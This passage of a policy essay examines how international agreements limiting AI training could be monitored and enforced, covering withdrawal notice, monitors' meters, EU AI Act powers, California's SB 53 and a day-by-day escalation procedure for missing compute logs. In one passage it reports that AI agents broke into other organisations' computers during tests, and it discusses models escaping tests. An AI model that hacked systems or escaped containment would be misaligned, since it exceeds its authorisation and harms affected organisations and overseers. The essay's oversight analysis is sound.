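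A notice period for withdrawal gives other governments time to respond. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. WISE International reported that Western lawyers considered North Korea still bound, while North Korea claimed that it had left and had suspended the effect only to allow talks with the United States. In January 2003, North Korea revived the old notice and claimed that its withdrawal took effect the next day. An AI agreement should require a new, full notice period after any suspension. Monitors should also keep full access during the notice period, since a developer might otherwise use that time to train the model it had agreed not to train.

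Meters and cameras can keep recording after monitors leave. The agreement could keep them in place until the notice expires and require the host state to return them undamaged. A host state can still end the recording, as North Korea did when it demanded that the IAEA remove its equipment. But if a meter stops on a known date, monitors who return will at least know which records to distrust.

Benefits that end when monitoring stops may be more persuasive. For example, foreign governments might let a developer with a valid certificate sell to public agencies or buy restricted chips, and the developer would lose both privileges if it expelled the monitors. The state itself might lose access to the mission's reports on its rival, which would matter most if it had joined to get them.

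Losing benefits doesn't always change behaviour. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation in April 2021 and restored them on 9 July 2026, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The Assad government gave up none of its hidden weapons to regain those rights. Inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of hidden chemical munitions only in May 2026, after a new government had taken power, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. A ruler who thinks his survival depends on a weapon will not trade it for voting rights. A developer that could lose a tenth of its sales might be easier to persuade.

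### What domestic law can compel

A host state can also use its own law against a developer that won't cooperate. The European Union now has the broadest relevant powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself, including by accessing source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

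The AI Office has so far used only the first of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, published on Mondaq, gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests asked about security, external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

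OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reported, citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' answers.

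*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. On that reading, the EU could investigate an escape but might have no power over a model that stayed within the developer's company, and a mission would often need to check that kind of internal use.

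American states rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and Illinois will add audits from 2028.

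Under the earlier deterrence formula, a smaller penalty requires a higher chance of detection. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would gain $5 billion from an undetected breach. A fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, so if the fine were the developer's only loss, deterrence would require a detection chance of about 77%. With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, the required chance would be more than 99.9%. These laws do not currently enforce any international limit on training, but a host state writing a law that did could use this comparison to set its penalty.

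### Turning a state's promise into a developer's duty

Suppose state B has promised to admit monitors, but a private developer on its territory refuses to hand over its logs. B could pass a law requiring its regulator to issue any mission request within the mandate as its own. The developer would then be refusing its own government, and the regulator could fine it. The regulator could also pass the logs to the mission under the agreed confidentiality rules, without giving foreign monitors any legal power over the company.

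The same law should permit developers to cooperate. A developer might otherwise worry that showing logs to a foreign monitor would breach a customer's contract or the country's export rules. If a developer challenges an order in court, the law should require it to preserve the records until the judge decides.

A milder version could follow the EU's rules. For certain AI systems that the AI Office oversees directly, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer, according to Mondaq. A host state could let its developers keep a limited right to refuse monitors while making it illegal to lie to them.

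The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, does not yet have such a law to support a mission. California can enforce SB 53 but cannot promise China access to a data centre, because foreign policy belongs to the federal government. Congress would probably have to act to make a federal promise of access binding on an unwilling company. The Chinese government could more easily order a private company to comply, but monitors would have to judge whether it had given the order.

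### Do threats drive out consent?

A government has less reason to admit monitors if their report could bring sanctions. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty within weeks of the demand for a special inspection. In 2009 it expelled inspectors out of anger at the Security Council's criticism of a missile launch, the Associated Press (2009) reported. Iran, too, restricted inspections after an adverse finding and military attacks. Monitors may also soften a report if they know a single word in it will trigger a crisis.

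But when refusals and breaches have no consequences, monitors can end up only watching, as they did in Ukraine. A developer that learns refusals lead only to more reports can keep refusing. North Korea's case doesn't settle whether threatening consequences helps, because the country had probably begun hiding plutonium before anyone threatened it, and the 1994 freeze followed both a threat of bombing and an offer of fuel.

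The most promising compromise is to make the loss of the other side's restraint the main consequence of a violation. If a developer in state B breaks a training limit, state A may exceed the same limit. B can hardly call this coercion, since A would have been free to do so without the agreement. B has no extra reason to refuse monitors unless it already planned to cheat. This won't deter a state that expects to win an unrestricted race, and A's response may come too late if B has already finished the forbidden model. But it is much easier to agree on than sanctions, and A can carry it out alone.

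### From a missing log to a referral

Suppose a developer in state B has promised to keep every model below 10²⁶ operations, and its largest declared model used 7 × 10²⁵. The job logs for 40,000 H100 chips are missing for ten days. In that time, the chips could have performed about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations (9.6 million chip-hours), enough to push that model over the limit. The procedure below uses the voting rules and deadlines suggested earlier.

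| Day | Step | Who decides | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitors request the logs by day 4 | The monitors' team leader | The developer says the request is outside the mandate |
| 4 | Monitors record a refusal, tell both governments and ask for network and power records by day 7 | The team leader | The developer sends incomplete records |
| 7 | State B orders the developer to produce the logs by day 14 | B's regulator | B has no such law, or a court suspends the order |
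| 14 | The mission sends the developer a draft finding, with ten days to reply | Seven monitors, with five votes needed for a breach | The monitors dispute a fact |
| 24 | The mission reports "not determined", declines to renew the certificate and asks B to explain within 14 days | The head of the mission, applying the agreed rules | Nobody relies on the certificate |
| 38 | The joint commission considers B's explanation | Two members from each government | The members split two against two |
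| 40 | The case goes to both governments unless the commission unanimously stops it | State A chooses a response from the agreed list | A puts a trade deal first |

The developer might find the logs on day 6, which would end the dispute. If it never finds them, the mission still can't report a breach, because missing logs are not direct evidence of one. The agreed response should therefore be mild, such as extra meters and weekly visits. A should be free to abandon its own limit only after a proven breach or repeated refusals.

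The procedure is probably most likely to fail on day 7, when B must choose between keeping its promise to A and protecting a company it may regard as a national asset. The automatic referral on day 40 prevents B from keeping the case in the commission indefinitely, but A may still decide that a few missing logs aren't worth a confrontation.

The procedure is also slow. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, so a forbidden model might be ready before the developer even received the draft finding. The notice to both governments on day 4 is therefore essential. The parties could also require the developer to switch off the 40,000 chips from day 4 until it produced the logs or an adequate substitute, for up to ten days. If each chip would otherwise earn $2 an hour, the developer would lose about $1.9 million a day, which should encourage it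 to search quickly. An honest developer with a failed disk could lose up to $19 million, so it would have a good reason to keep a second copy of its logs.
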